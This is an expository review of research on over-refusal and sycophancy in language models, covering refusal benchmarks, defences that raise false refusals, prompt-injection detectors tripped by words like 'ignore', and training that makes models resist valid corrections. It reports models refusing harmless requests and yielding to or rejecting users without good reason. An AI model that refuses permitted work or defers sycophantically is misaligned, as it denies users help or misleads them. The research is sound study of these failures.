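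By 2024 the test had become easy for some models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70b answered nearly all 250 safe prompts properly. They built a larger test automatically. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts in ten categories, then rewrote each as five harmless prompts that other models might still refuse. Three more models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. OR-Bench contains 80,000 supposedly safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts.

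Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). The individual scores are now out of date. On the hard subset, Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the safe prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% and GPT-4o 7%. An early version of GPT-3.5 refused 57% of the safe prompts and a later one 13%, but the later one also refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

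These rates overstate how often users were refused, because the hard subset contains only prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Selecting prompts this way may also raise the share that are mislabelled. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote were actually harmful. If models are ten times as likely to refuse those as the safe ones, about 15% of the refused prompts are harmful and should be refused.

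The study also shows how easily developers can move a model along its ROC curve. A system prompt asking the later GPT-3.5 to be both helpful and safe raised refusals by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on safe ones. The model became much stricter but not noticeably better at telling the two kinds of prompts apart (d' was about 1.4 before and after), which agrees with what Gupta and Tanwisuth found.

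*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) provides more recent scores, although the newest models tested already have successors. It generates new prompts for each test, so models cannot have memorised them. The harmful prompts are based on a database of real AI incidents and the harmless ones on Wikipedia. The last two columns below are derived from its figures.

| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts refused | d' | c |
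|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 32.2% | 2.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 16.1% | 3.4 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 7.2% | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 3.2% | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 0.4% | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 3.9% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Grok 4 distinguish harmful from harmless prompts about equally well and differ mainly in their threshold for refusing. GPT-4o distinguishes them less well than Grok 4. It handled about as many harmful prompts safely but refused roughly ten times as many harmless ones. Gemini 3 refused no harmless prompts, but handled only 55.5% of the harmful ones safely.

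Across the 14 models in the study's main tables, the rank correlation between safety and refusal of harmless prompts is about 0.78, so the link that Cui and colleagues found still holds in newer models. This correlation compares different models, though, and could arise because some developers choose a low threshold for refusal, even if better training could reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals. The d' values are also rough, because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different sources and a model may partly be distinguishing topics.

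### Which harmless inputs to test

A defence can cause few refusals on one set of harmless inputs and many more on another. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on LLaDA-8B, an open language model. Self-Reminder adds a safety reminder to the user's request, and RPO adds text optimised to resist attacks. With either defence, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, refusals rose from 12.2% to 20.6% with Self-Reminder and to 28.3% with RPO.

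The samples were small (180 prompts from each test), so the larger increase amounts to about 29 prompts. The ordinary questions could hardly have revealed this increase, because a question such as a geometry problem contains nothing that a safety reminder would make suspicious. A detector that used the model's internal representation of the prompt left XSTest refusals at 12.2%, so a defence does not have to raise them.

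Difficult lookalikes are not enough either. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences on six open models, using XSTest and a set of real user questions from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The table shows full refusals of safe prompts before and after adding the defence.

| Defence and model | Open Assistant | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
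| Self-Defend on Mistral | 2.0% → 67.7% | 0.4% → 80.8% |
| Self-Defend on Llama | 1.6% → 4.4% | 4.8% → 17.2% |
| Perplexity filter on Mistral | 2.0% → 43.3% | 0.4% → 11.6% |
| LlamaGuard on Mistral | 2.0% → 2.0% | 0.4% → 0.8% |
| PriorityGoal on Phi | 2.8% → 2.0% | 0.8% → 16.4% |
| PriorityGoal on Qwen | 1.6% → 1.2% | 8.0% → 5.6% |

The perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, led to more refusals of ordinary questions than of XSTest prompts on all six models. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that over-refusal is consistently worse on XSTest. The difference may arise because real messages can contain typing errors, code or unusual formatting, while XSTest prompts are short, tidy sentences.

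The same defence can also affect models differently. Self-Defend, which makes a model examine the request before answering, cut the share of unsafe prompts that Llama accepted from 7.5% to 1.5%. Combined with the XSTest refusals, these rates give a d' of about 3.1 both before and after, so the defence acted like a lower threshold for refusal. On Mistral, it cut unsafe acceptances from 28% to 1%, but the model started to refuse almost everything and d' fell from about 3.2 to 1.5. PriorityGoal, an added safety instruction, made Phi stricter but Qwen slightly more lenient, with Qwen's acceptance of unsafe prompts rising from 15% to 19%.

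A test therefore needs ordinary traffic to estimate how many users a defence will affect, and lookalikes to find out whether the defence reacts to the wrong cues. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs from an Unveiling Perspective* (2025), models refused harmless prompts far more often when the researchers picked prompts near the models' own boundary between answering and refusing than when they used OR-Bench's general pool. Prompts picked this way are good for finding weaknesses, but their refusal rate is a poor estimate of how often models refuse harmless prompts in everyday use.

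### Trigger words in injection detectors

*Prompt injection* detectors can learn the same kind of shortcut. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in data the model will process, such as an email or a web page. Many injections tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, so a detector may flag the word "ignore" wherever it appears. An email asking a colleague to ignore the previous invoice would then look like an attack.

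*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this called NotInject, made up of 339 harmless texts that contain words typical of injections. The accuracy of leading detectors fell to around 60%, meaning they wrongly flagged around 40% of the texts. The fix resembles the one for refusal triggers. The researchers ran individual words and word pieces through their detector, generated harmless texts containing the ones it flagged, and retrained the detector with those texts included.

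### Changing what the model learns from a refusal

Kim and Kim changed the refusal examples, whereas retraining on triggers changes the helpful ones. A typical refusal opens with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gives a reason. They removed the stock sentence and kept the reason. When asked how to blow up a house, the resulting model warns that this is illegal and dangerous, without giving instructions.

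On Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with safe XSTest prompts rose from 39% to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. Mistral showed a similar gain, and its harmful compliance rose from 1% to 4% and from 0% to 6% on the same two tests. Llama's d', a measure of how well it separates safe from harmful prompts, rose from about 1.8 to 2.1 even on MaliciousInstruct, the less favourable test, so only part of the gain comes from a higher threshold for refusing. Results on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts hardly changed.

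Reasons that named the requested action worked even better. Llama's compliance on XSTest reached 80% with specific reasons like "counterfeiting money is illegal", compared with 66% for vague ones like "this kind of behavior is illegal".

The stock sentence seems to be harmful largely because it is always the same. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to safety, before every reason, XSTest compliance fell from 71% to 44%. Using fifteen different refusal sentences gave 55% compliance, compared with 39% for the original wording. A fixed opening probably lets the model succeed in training by linking one phrase to whatever the harmful requests have in common, while a specific reason depends on what each request asks for. The researchers also checked which words most affected the model's response to 79 safe XSTest prompts. After standard refusal training, isolated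 risky words dominated in 48 prompts and informative phrases in only 7. After training on reasons alone, informative phrases dominated in 78.

Lu and colleagues try to separate harmful prompts from their harmless lookalikes before ordinary refusal training begins. Their *contrastive refinement* uses 500 harmful prompts and the 250 safe XSTest prompts to move the model's internal representations of the two groups apart, with the most weight on the pairs whose representations are most similar. If this lowers the similarity K, less of the refusal should spread to safe prompts.

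On Llama-3-8B, compliance with safe OR-Bench prompts rose from 59% to 85%, while the share of harmful prompts handled safely fell from 93% to 91%. On Qwen2.5-7B, compliance rose from 34% to 71% and safe handling fell from 95% to 94%. The gains on XSTest are weaker evidence because its prompts were used in training. Just adding those prompts, paired with helpful answers, to refusal training raised OR-Bench compliance to 53% on Qwen and left Llama at 59%.

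The method also reduced Llama's performance outside safety. Its accuracy on one set of elementary science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and a model acting as judge preferred the trained version's answers to the ordinary version's only 46% of the time. Some of this loss may be avoidable, since the contrastive stage did little to protect what the model already knew.

### Rewarding the answer separately

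Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, which could help them notice that a suspicious request is harmless. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this reasoning often just justifies a decision the model would have made anyway. They trained a small model, SEAR-1.5B. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the reasoning for exploring harmful interpretations, up to a limit, and the final answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they rewarded the model for being helpful.

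When the researchers added the rewards together and applied the total to the whole text, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts got worse. Applying each reward to a separate part of the text kept both problems under control.

SEAR-1.5B was tested for compliance on XSTest, FalseReject and a third set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and for safety against two automated attacks. Its combined score was 0.930, compared with 0.892 for training that rewarded only the final result. The score is the quadratic mean of the two rates (the square root of the average of their squares), which is lenient towards systems that do well on only one of them. A system that refused everything would still score 0.71. The result also comes from a single model size. The method deliberately produces harmful reasoning, so it suits only products that hide the reasoning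 from users.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes *safe completions*, a method OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The training grades the model's answer instead of teaching it to first decide whether to accept the request. An answer earns a high reward only if it is both safe and helpful. If a user asks how much energy it takes to ignite a particular firework, the model can explain the general principles and point to the manufacturer's instructions while leaving out details that would help someone build a bomb. An honest user gets something useful even if the model is unsure of their intent.

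OpenAI reports that this made its models safer and more helpful, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. On SSP-Bench, GPT-5 has a d' of 3.3 and GPT-4o has 2.2, which is compatible with that report, but the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5 also refused more harmless prompts than GPT-4o (7.2% against 3.9%), so better discrimination did not by itself make it more lenient.

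Partial answers make false alarms harder to measure. Kim and Kim count an overly cautious answer to a safe prompt as a failure to comply, but a test that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" may count it as a success. A model trained on safe completions could therefore have a low refusal rate and still give many honest users less than they needed.

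## Models trained to resist pressure that also resist correction

Refusal training can go wrong because a model learns the wrong cues. Training can also make a model stricter with honest inputs when the behaviour developers want to remove depends on the same mechanisms as one they want to keep. The best-studied case is *sycophancy*, in which a model gives in to a user's view without good reason. Language models often abandon a correct answer just because a user objects, and developers can train them not to. But users also object when the model is wrong, and a model trained this way may stick to its wrong answers too.

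Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, ran an early experiment on this problem. They had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, argue about trivia questions for up to four turns. Each model first answered on its own, because otherwise the second tended to adopt the first one's answer. As persuaders, the models argued from logic, emotion or credibility. The researchers told listeners to be either receptive or resistant and generated a separate reply for each instruction, so every conversation branched into a tree of possible exchanges.

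They then scored each reply by whether it was correct and by what it led to:

score(reply) = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all direct continuations

Under this rule, even a bare "I disagree" can score well if correct answers follow from it. The researchers paired replies that gave different answers at the same turn, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring one. *Resist-only* training used pairs in which the better reply kept a correct answer, and *accept-only* training used pairs in which it gave up a wrong one. *Balanced* training mixed the two in equal parts.

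Resist-only training looked excellent on tests that contained only misleading pressure. An adversary arguing for false claims convinced the larger Llama-3.1-70B 61% of the time before training, 15% after resist-only training and 23% after balanced training. In another test, the researchers questioned the model's answer and asked whether it was sure. The original model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the resist-only model's fell by 0.4 points.

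But the resist-only model had scored 44% before the challenge. In some training runs it had stopped answering questions altogether, so it had no answers to change when challenged. The balanced model scored about 73% both before and after the challenge.

### A change of bias in Mistral-7B

The researchers also built a test with both kinds of challenge. In half the dialogues, the model's current answer was correct and the other speaker argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the current answer was wrong and the other speaker argued for the correct one.

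We can analyse the results with d', which measures discrimination, and c, which measures response bias. Here "yes" means the model changes its answer, so a high d' means it does this much more often when a challenge is correct than when it is wrong, and a positive c means it tends to keep its answer. The table gives the figures for Mistral-7B, with d' and c calculated from the published accuracies.

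| Training | Changed after a correct challenge | Changed after a wrong challenge | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 74.7% | −0.26 | −0.53 |
| Accept-only | 62.6% | 79.1% | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Resist-only | 22.4% | 35.3% | −0.38 | +0.57 |
| Balanced | 59.2% | 47.0% | +0.31 | −0.08 |

Resist-only training moved c by 1.1. It moved d' by only about 0.1, a small change compared with the variation between training runs. The model gave way to wrong challenges about half as often as before, and to correct ones about a third as often. It resisted more challenges but was no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. Its overall accuracy on the test fell only slightly, from 45.4% to 43.6%, because the mistakes it now avoided nearly offset the corrections it now refused.

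The negative values of d' are probably an artefact of the scoring, rather than a sign that Mistral found wrong challenges more convincing than correct ones. The second column counts only cases where the model reached the correct answer. The third column is 100% minus accuracy, so it includes any wrong answer, whether or not the other speaker had suggested it. If the original model gave a third answer in 9% of cases, it changed its answer equally often after both kinds of challenge, and its true d' was about zero. The same scoring applies to every row, so comparisons between rows are more reliable than the values themselves.

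Balanced training improved discrimination, raising Mistral's d' by almost 0.6. By the same calculation, Llama-3.1-70B's d' rose from 0.4 to 1.3. Resist-only training reduced the share of correct answers the 70B model kept when wrongly challenged, from 54.5% to 50.7%. If the training had only made the model more stubborn, that share would have risen, so the likely cause is the runs that collapsed into refusal.

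Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what the balanced version of Llama-3.1-8B relied on when it changed its answer. They could predict its choice 96% of the time from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Balanced training had apparently taught the model to compare the two answers and keep the more plausible one.

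This makes the model hard to pressure, but it also limits what a user can teach it. The model would still tend to reject a correct answer that it rates as implausible, perhaps because the answer concerns an event after its training. Trivia questions seldom test this, since the answer was often in the model's training data even if the model fails to produce it unprompted.

### Corrections that fine-tuned models turned down

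A later experiment found the same over-correction in models trained on data designed specifically to reduce sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a hesitant user who suggested the correct answer. After fine-tuning to disagree with users' false claims, LLaMA2 accepted only 35% of these corrections, Mistral 27% and Qwen2.5 47%.

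The experiment included no acceptance rate for untreated models, so the size of the drop is unknown. The nearest comparison is a plain instruction to think step by step, with which the same three models accepted 61% to 75% of correct suggestions. But a high acceptance rate can come from a model that accepts any suggestion, right or wrong. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Mistral with that instruction was right only 9% of the time, compared with 8% with no treatment and 24% after fine-tuning.

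The researchers' own method, SMART, did better on both measures. It searches for good lines of reasoning, then trains the model with a reward for each step that reduces its uncertainty about the correct answer. Mistral trained with SMART was right 43% of the time despite misleading suggestions and accepted 65% of valid corrections, compared with 24% and 27% after fine-tuning. Since both figures improved, SMART must have made the model better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

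### Unsupported yielding and rational updating

In those experiments, a correct suggestion and a wrong one could come with equally good arguments, or with none. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separated pressure from evidence. They define *unsupported yielding* as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back without new information, and *rational updating* as replacing a wrong answer with the correct one after receiving relevant evidence.

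The test has two turns. The model first answers a question on its own. If the answer is correct, a user then proposes a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the correct one. In another condition, the user presents the same note as a personal opinion. The questions came from four collections: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about less famous people and things), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (mathematics problems).

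Before any training, the four open models in the study yielded to pressure in 17% to 74% of cases on average, and updated on evidence in 54% to 64%. All four updated less often when the evidence came as the user's opinion, with Qwen3-8B, for example, falling from 54% to 40%. Models can therefore yield too easily to a user's bare assertion and still discount good evidence because a user supplied it.

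Ma and colleagues then trained the models on examples of resisting pressure, examples of updating, or both. The table shows how much yielding and updating changed for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, when the evidence was presented as a neutral note. A good result is a fall in yielding and a rise in updating.

| Questions | Pressure training: yielding | Pressure training: updating | Joint training: yielding | Joint training: updating |
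|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, training against pressure alone cut the share of honest corrections the model accepted by 54 points, from about 80% to roughly a quarter. On PopQA, the same kind of training made the model better at both resisting pressure and accepting corrections. Combining these changes with the rates from before training gives an estimate of d', which measures how well the model distinguishes evidence from pressure. It rises from about 0.2 to 1.7 on PopQA and falls from about −0.5 to −0.8 on EX-FEVER. These estimates are rough because the rates from before training were measured on a separate set of questions.

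The notes may explain the difference. A PopQA note often contains the answer, such as the name of the state whose capital is Magdeburg. For a true-or-false claim, the model has to compare the note with the claim to work out the verdict, so a general habit of keeping its first answer has more chance to interfere. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Across all models and question sets, pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but it made updating worse in 9 of those 12. This count somewhat overstates the problem because it includes any decline under either presentation of the evidence, and the TruthfulQA test had only about 120 questions. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B is among the 9 because its updating on the user's version of the note fell by 3 points, or about two questions. The large losses on EX-FEVER and AQuA are much harder to dismiss.

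Training on both kinds of example helped only in some cases. On EX-FEVER, it kept four-fifths of Llama-3.1-8B's gain in resistance without making the model worse at updating. On AQuA, it made the model yield more. In 7 of the 16 cases, one behaviour still improved while the other got worse. Qwen3-8B, which yielded least before training, accounted for three of the seven, and training it only against pressure made it yield more on all four question sets. A developer therefore can't assume that adding examples of good corrections will solve the problem, or that a model which already resists pressure will benefit from more training.

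### Shared machinery inside the model

Training a model to ignore pressure could also affect how it uses evidence. Giving in to pressure and accepting evidence both involve letting a later message override the model's first answer, and the same internal parts may do this in both cases.

Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron, a unit in the network, contributed to yielding and to updating. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 most important neurons were the same for both behaviours, depending on the model. Chance would produce almost no overlap. They also measured the average direction in which each type of message shifted the model's internal state. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across all models and question sets, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

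This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared each conversation with one that had no second message, so part of the overlap may come from receiving any second message. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Lee found a cosine of 0.785 between two similar directions. Shuffling the labels should have destroyed any real relationship, but Lee still got values of 0.6 to 0.9 and withdrew the measurement.

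Removing parts of the model and watching what changes is a better test. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model gave in to a user without good reason. For every eligible weight w (one of the billions of numbers that training sets), they estimated what would happen to the loss ℓ, which is high when the model finds an answer improbable, if they set that weight to zero:

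change in ℓ ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive score means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic answer less likely. The researchers left unchanged the weights that mattered most for ordinary factual answers and general instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero, or about one weight in ten million.

Both models became less sycophantic, including on new questions and under forms of pressure not used to choose the weights. Their scores on reading, factual recall and programming stayed close to those of the original models. But they also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tool results, even when these gave the correct answer. They could still learn an arbitrary labelling scheme from examples in the prompt, so they had not stopped using the prompt altogether.

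The researchers next repeated the selection using examples of updating on reliable sources, with no sycophancy. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. That overlap is substantial but well below the 70% to 85% shared by two selections for sycophancy made with different samples of examples. The researchers also deliberately left useful updating out of the examples used to choose which weights to spare, to see whether updating would suffer. The experiment therefore shows that removing sycophancy can damage updating if nothing is done to protect it, but not how much protection could help.

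### Frontier models that follow everyone or no one

In the same study, Shapira and colleagues tested newer commercial models using only their responses. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a claim about the answer, and varied who made the claim. Two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) all followed false claims from experts or reference works more often than the same claims from the user. Telling the models that the user would never see the answer made little difference, although checks confirmed that they understood this. A tendency to please the user therefore explains little of this behaviour. The models seem to treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight.

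Another comparison used questions the model had already answered, half correctly and half wrongly, and suggested a wrong answer to the first half and the correct answer to the second. When the suggestion came from the user, Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Opus 5 would look far better on a sycophancy test. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

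These averages limit how well either model could have told correct suggestions from wrong ones. If the trustworthy source's correct and wrong suggestions count equally, Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the correct ones, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Opus 5 therefore missed many useful corrections, while Sonnet 5 accepted almost any suggestion labeled as coming from a trustworthy source.

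A difference between two models could simply reflect how sure each was of its first answer. The researchers therefore also applied remedies for sycophancy to each model, such as a system prompt warning it about the user's opinions. The prompts mentioned only the user, but the models' trust in other sources fell too. The drop in trust in the user and the drop in trust in other sources had a correlation of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones, so remedies that reduced one more tended to reduce the other more. The two drops could still differ in size, so a remedy could do more good than harm.

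### Room to reason

Every question in Shapira and colleagues' tests of commercial models ended with an instruction to return only the letter of the chosen option. Lee's results suggest that this instruction could matter a lot. Lee asked four open models multiple-choice questions, told them their answer didn't seem right, and let them write a reply before giving a final answer. The main variable was the length of the reply.

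When its replies were limited to 96 tokens, enough for a short paragraph, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its correct answers on a general knowledge test and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. The d' measure used for Mistral-7B rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. The longer replies made the model more willing to change its answers, but mainly they made the changes more accurate. On a set of school science questions, it abandoned 3.6% of its correct answers at both limits, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 21% to 50%.

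Whether such a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is its initial accuracy, *r* the share of wrong answers it repairs and *k* the share of correct answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × k

Qwen3-4B with long replies starts with 66% of its answers correct. When challenged, it repairs 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandons 13.6% of its correct ones, a calculated gain of 5.7 percentage points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). A challenge raises accuracy whenever the model's initial accuracy is below r / (r + k), where *r* is the share of wrong answers it repairs and *k* is the share of correct answers it abandons. For Qwen3-4B this threshold is 76%. OLMo-2 7B started above its own threshold on the science questions (76.6% against 74.2%), and its estimated accuracy fell slightly. A model that is right 95% of the time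 has 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so a challenge helps only if the model repairs wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons correct ones.

Lee also looked for a common signal inside the models by training a probe on their internal states to distinguish wrong answers that a model would keep from those it would correct. Lee then used the probe to predict which correct answers the model would abandon. In all three models tested, the probe improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone when replies were short, but added nothing when they were long. A single tendency to change answers seems to govern both behaviours when the model has no room to work through the question, but not when it does.

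This weakens the case that the two behaviours are inseparable, but it doesn't establish that developers can suppress one safely. Lee's attempts mostly used answers without reasoning. In Qwen3-4B, pushing the model's internal state towards holding firm cut abandoned answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut repairs from 13.8% to 1.5%. The models were small, and the only challenge was a bare objection, so every repair came from the model reconsidering its answer without new evidence from the user.

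Longer answers aren't a guarantee either. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models and found that similar changes of answer could come from different behaviour. On arithmetic problems, one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. When the researchers added a written derivation to the conversation, it could keep a model from abandoning a wrong answer as well as a correct one.

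Their results also suggest that hardening can look successful against one form of pressure and fail against another. Using short moral scenarios, they compared how often models changed their verdicts when users stated the opposite opinion and when users merely disputed the verdict. They did not measure whether the verdicts were correct. Because some models change their answers when simply asked again, each figure is the increase over a repeat of the same conversation without the user's objection. An opposing opinion, stated fairly confidently, raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 percentage points, while a mild dispute raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated.

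### How much a model should change its mind

So far, a "good" change of answer has mostly meant a change to the correct one. This makes scoring easy but is an unfair standard for the model, which can't see the correct answer. An unsupported claim can happen to be true, and good evidence can support a wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging a change by the support available at the time.

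Users can be wrong without trying to manipulate the model. If someone sincerely misremembers a date, the model should give the objection as much weight as it deserves as evidence, but still keep the correct date.

Bayes' rule says how much that is. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use it as a standard for language models. For a claim X and evidence E,

P(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × P(not X)]

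Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and a user objects. If the user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones, the probability that the answer is wrong rises from 20% to 43%, so the model should become less sure but keep its answer. If the user is a careful proofreader who objects to 90% of wrong answers and only 5% of correct ones, the probability rises to 82%, and the model should change its answer or at least check it. If the user objects to every answer, the objection carries no information, and the probability should stay at 20%.

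A model trained to ignore all three objections is right to ignore the last one, but it also wrongly rejects the proofreader's honest objection. How far the probability must rise before the model changes its answer also depends on how harmful each mistake would be, since wrongly changing a drug dose can be worse than wrongly defending a football score.

In practice nobody knows how often a particular user objects to correct answers. Atwell and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking the model for its own probabilities, calculating what Bayes' rule implies, and comparing the result with the probability the model states. They used uncertain questions, such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is moral. To isolate sycophancy, they compared the effect of the user's opinion with that of the same opinion from a third person. Attributing the opinion to the user rather than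 a third person multiplied the odds by about 1.9 in Llama 3.2 3B, but only by about 1.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some models moved too little in response to the evidence, and a sycophantic push usually brought these models closer to the Bayesian answer. Some of this improvement is to be expected, since any modest push in the right direction reduces the error of an estimate that is too low. Even so, hardening such a model by removing its deference to users can increase its errors, because the deference had been offsetting its underuse of evidence.

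The standard tests only whether a model's probabilities fit together, so a model with badly mistaken beliefs can pass. The calculation also leaves out the user's opinion as evidence, so any response to that opinion counts as a departure from the ideal. That is reasonable if the user has no special knowledge, but users often know more than a stranger would about their own symptoms or code.

Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on answers that followed Bayes' rule closely. Its stated probabilities became more consistent, and in one set of measurements the extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale. But the effect of a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model stopped favouring the user partly because it gave more weight to other people's opinions. A variant that trained the model to prefer the more Bayesian of two answers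 left a larger extra effect of the user's opinion (0.41) but raised the third person's effect less (to 0.29).

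## People trained to spot manipulation

Psychologists have disagreed for several years about whether training people to resist manipulation also makes them more suspicious of honest information. Most of the argument concerns *inoculation*, also called prebunking, which exposes people to weakened manipulation in the hope that they will recognise the real thing later, much as a vaccine uses a weakened virus to prepare the immune system. The idea dates from the 1960s, when the psychologist William McGuire used it to protect particular beliefs from attack. Newer versions teach people to recognise general techniques of manipulation.

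The best-known version is *Bad News*, a free browser game that over a million people have played. The player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. The game takes about 15 minutes, and the player earns badges for six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Researchers usually test these games by asking people to rate the reliability of headlines before and after playing. In these tests, true headlines are the honest inputs, and a player who calls one false raises a false alarm.

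### Tests without true headlines

People trust fake headlines less after playing the game Bad News. To find out whether players also become more suspicious of honest news, researchers have to look at ratings of true headlines, which they have often ignored.

*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, measures how credible people find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it. Because both measures cover only misleading content, they can't show whether prebunking also makes people believe or share true news less.

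Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the raw data from five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!. One of those papers, from 2020, showed people 18 fake headlines and 3 true ones but reported only the ratings of the fake ones. The reanalysis used both sets of ratings. It measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve and response bias by an index called B″D, which runs from −1 to 1. A higher B″D means that people are more willing to call headlines false, which is the reverse of c.

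The table shows the largest dataset, from 2019, and the two groups in the 2020 experiment.

| Game and true headlines used | People | Area under the curve | B″D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, famous headlines | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| Bad News, obscure headlines | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| Tetris, obscure headlines | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |

With obscure headlines, Bad News players improved about as little as Tetris players at telling true from false, but they called more headlines false, including true ones. The pooled results look similar. Discrimination rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the eight groups that played Bad News or Go Viral!, and by 0.09 in the five that played Tetris or nothing. That difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. Bias towards "false" rose by 0.57 in the Bad News and Go Viral! groups and by 0.16 in the others, a difference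 of 0.41 that is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.012).

The title of the reanalysis slightly overstates its results. Its results give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.38 for the games' extra effect on discrimination, so a useful improvement is still possible.

B″D can also rise without players rejecting more true news. In the 2019 data, it rose because players rejected more fake headlines, while they accepted true ones about as often as before. In the 2020 data, players became less willing to believe either kind.

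### Headlines that nobody doubts

Discrimination clearly improved in only one study in the table, the 2019 one, and the improvement was slight. Its two true headlines said that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Before playing, people rated them 6.1 out of 7 on average. The fake headlines, which the researchers had made up, averaged 2.6. One of them was about a salary dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*.

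If Bad News makes players more doubtful of anything they are unsure about, their ratings of fake headlines will drop, but their ratings of famous true ones, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union, will probably stay near the top. The gap between the ratings then widens, and even the area under the curve can rise. The true headlines in the 2020 experiment were about less famous matters, such as low television ratings for the Super Bowl. Their average rating was 4.6, so doubt could lower it too.

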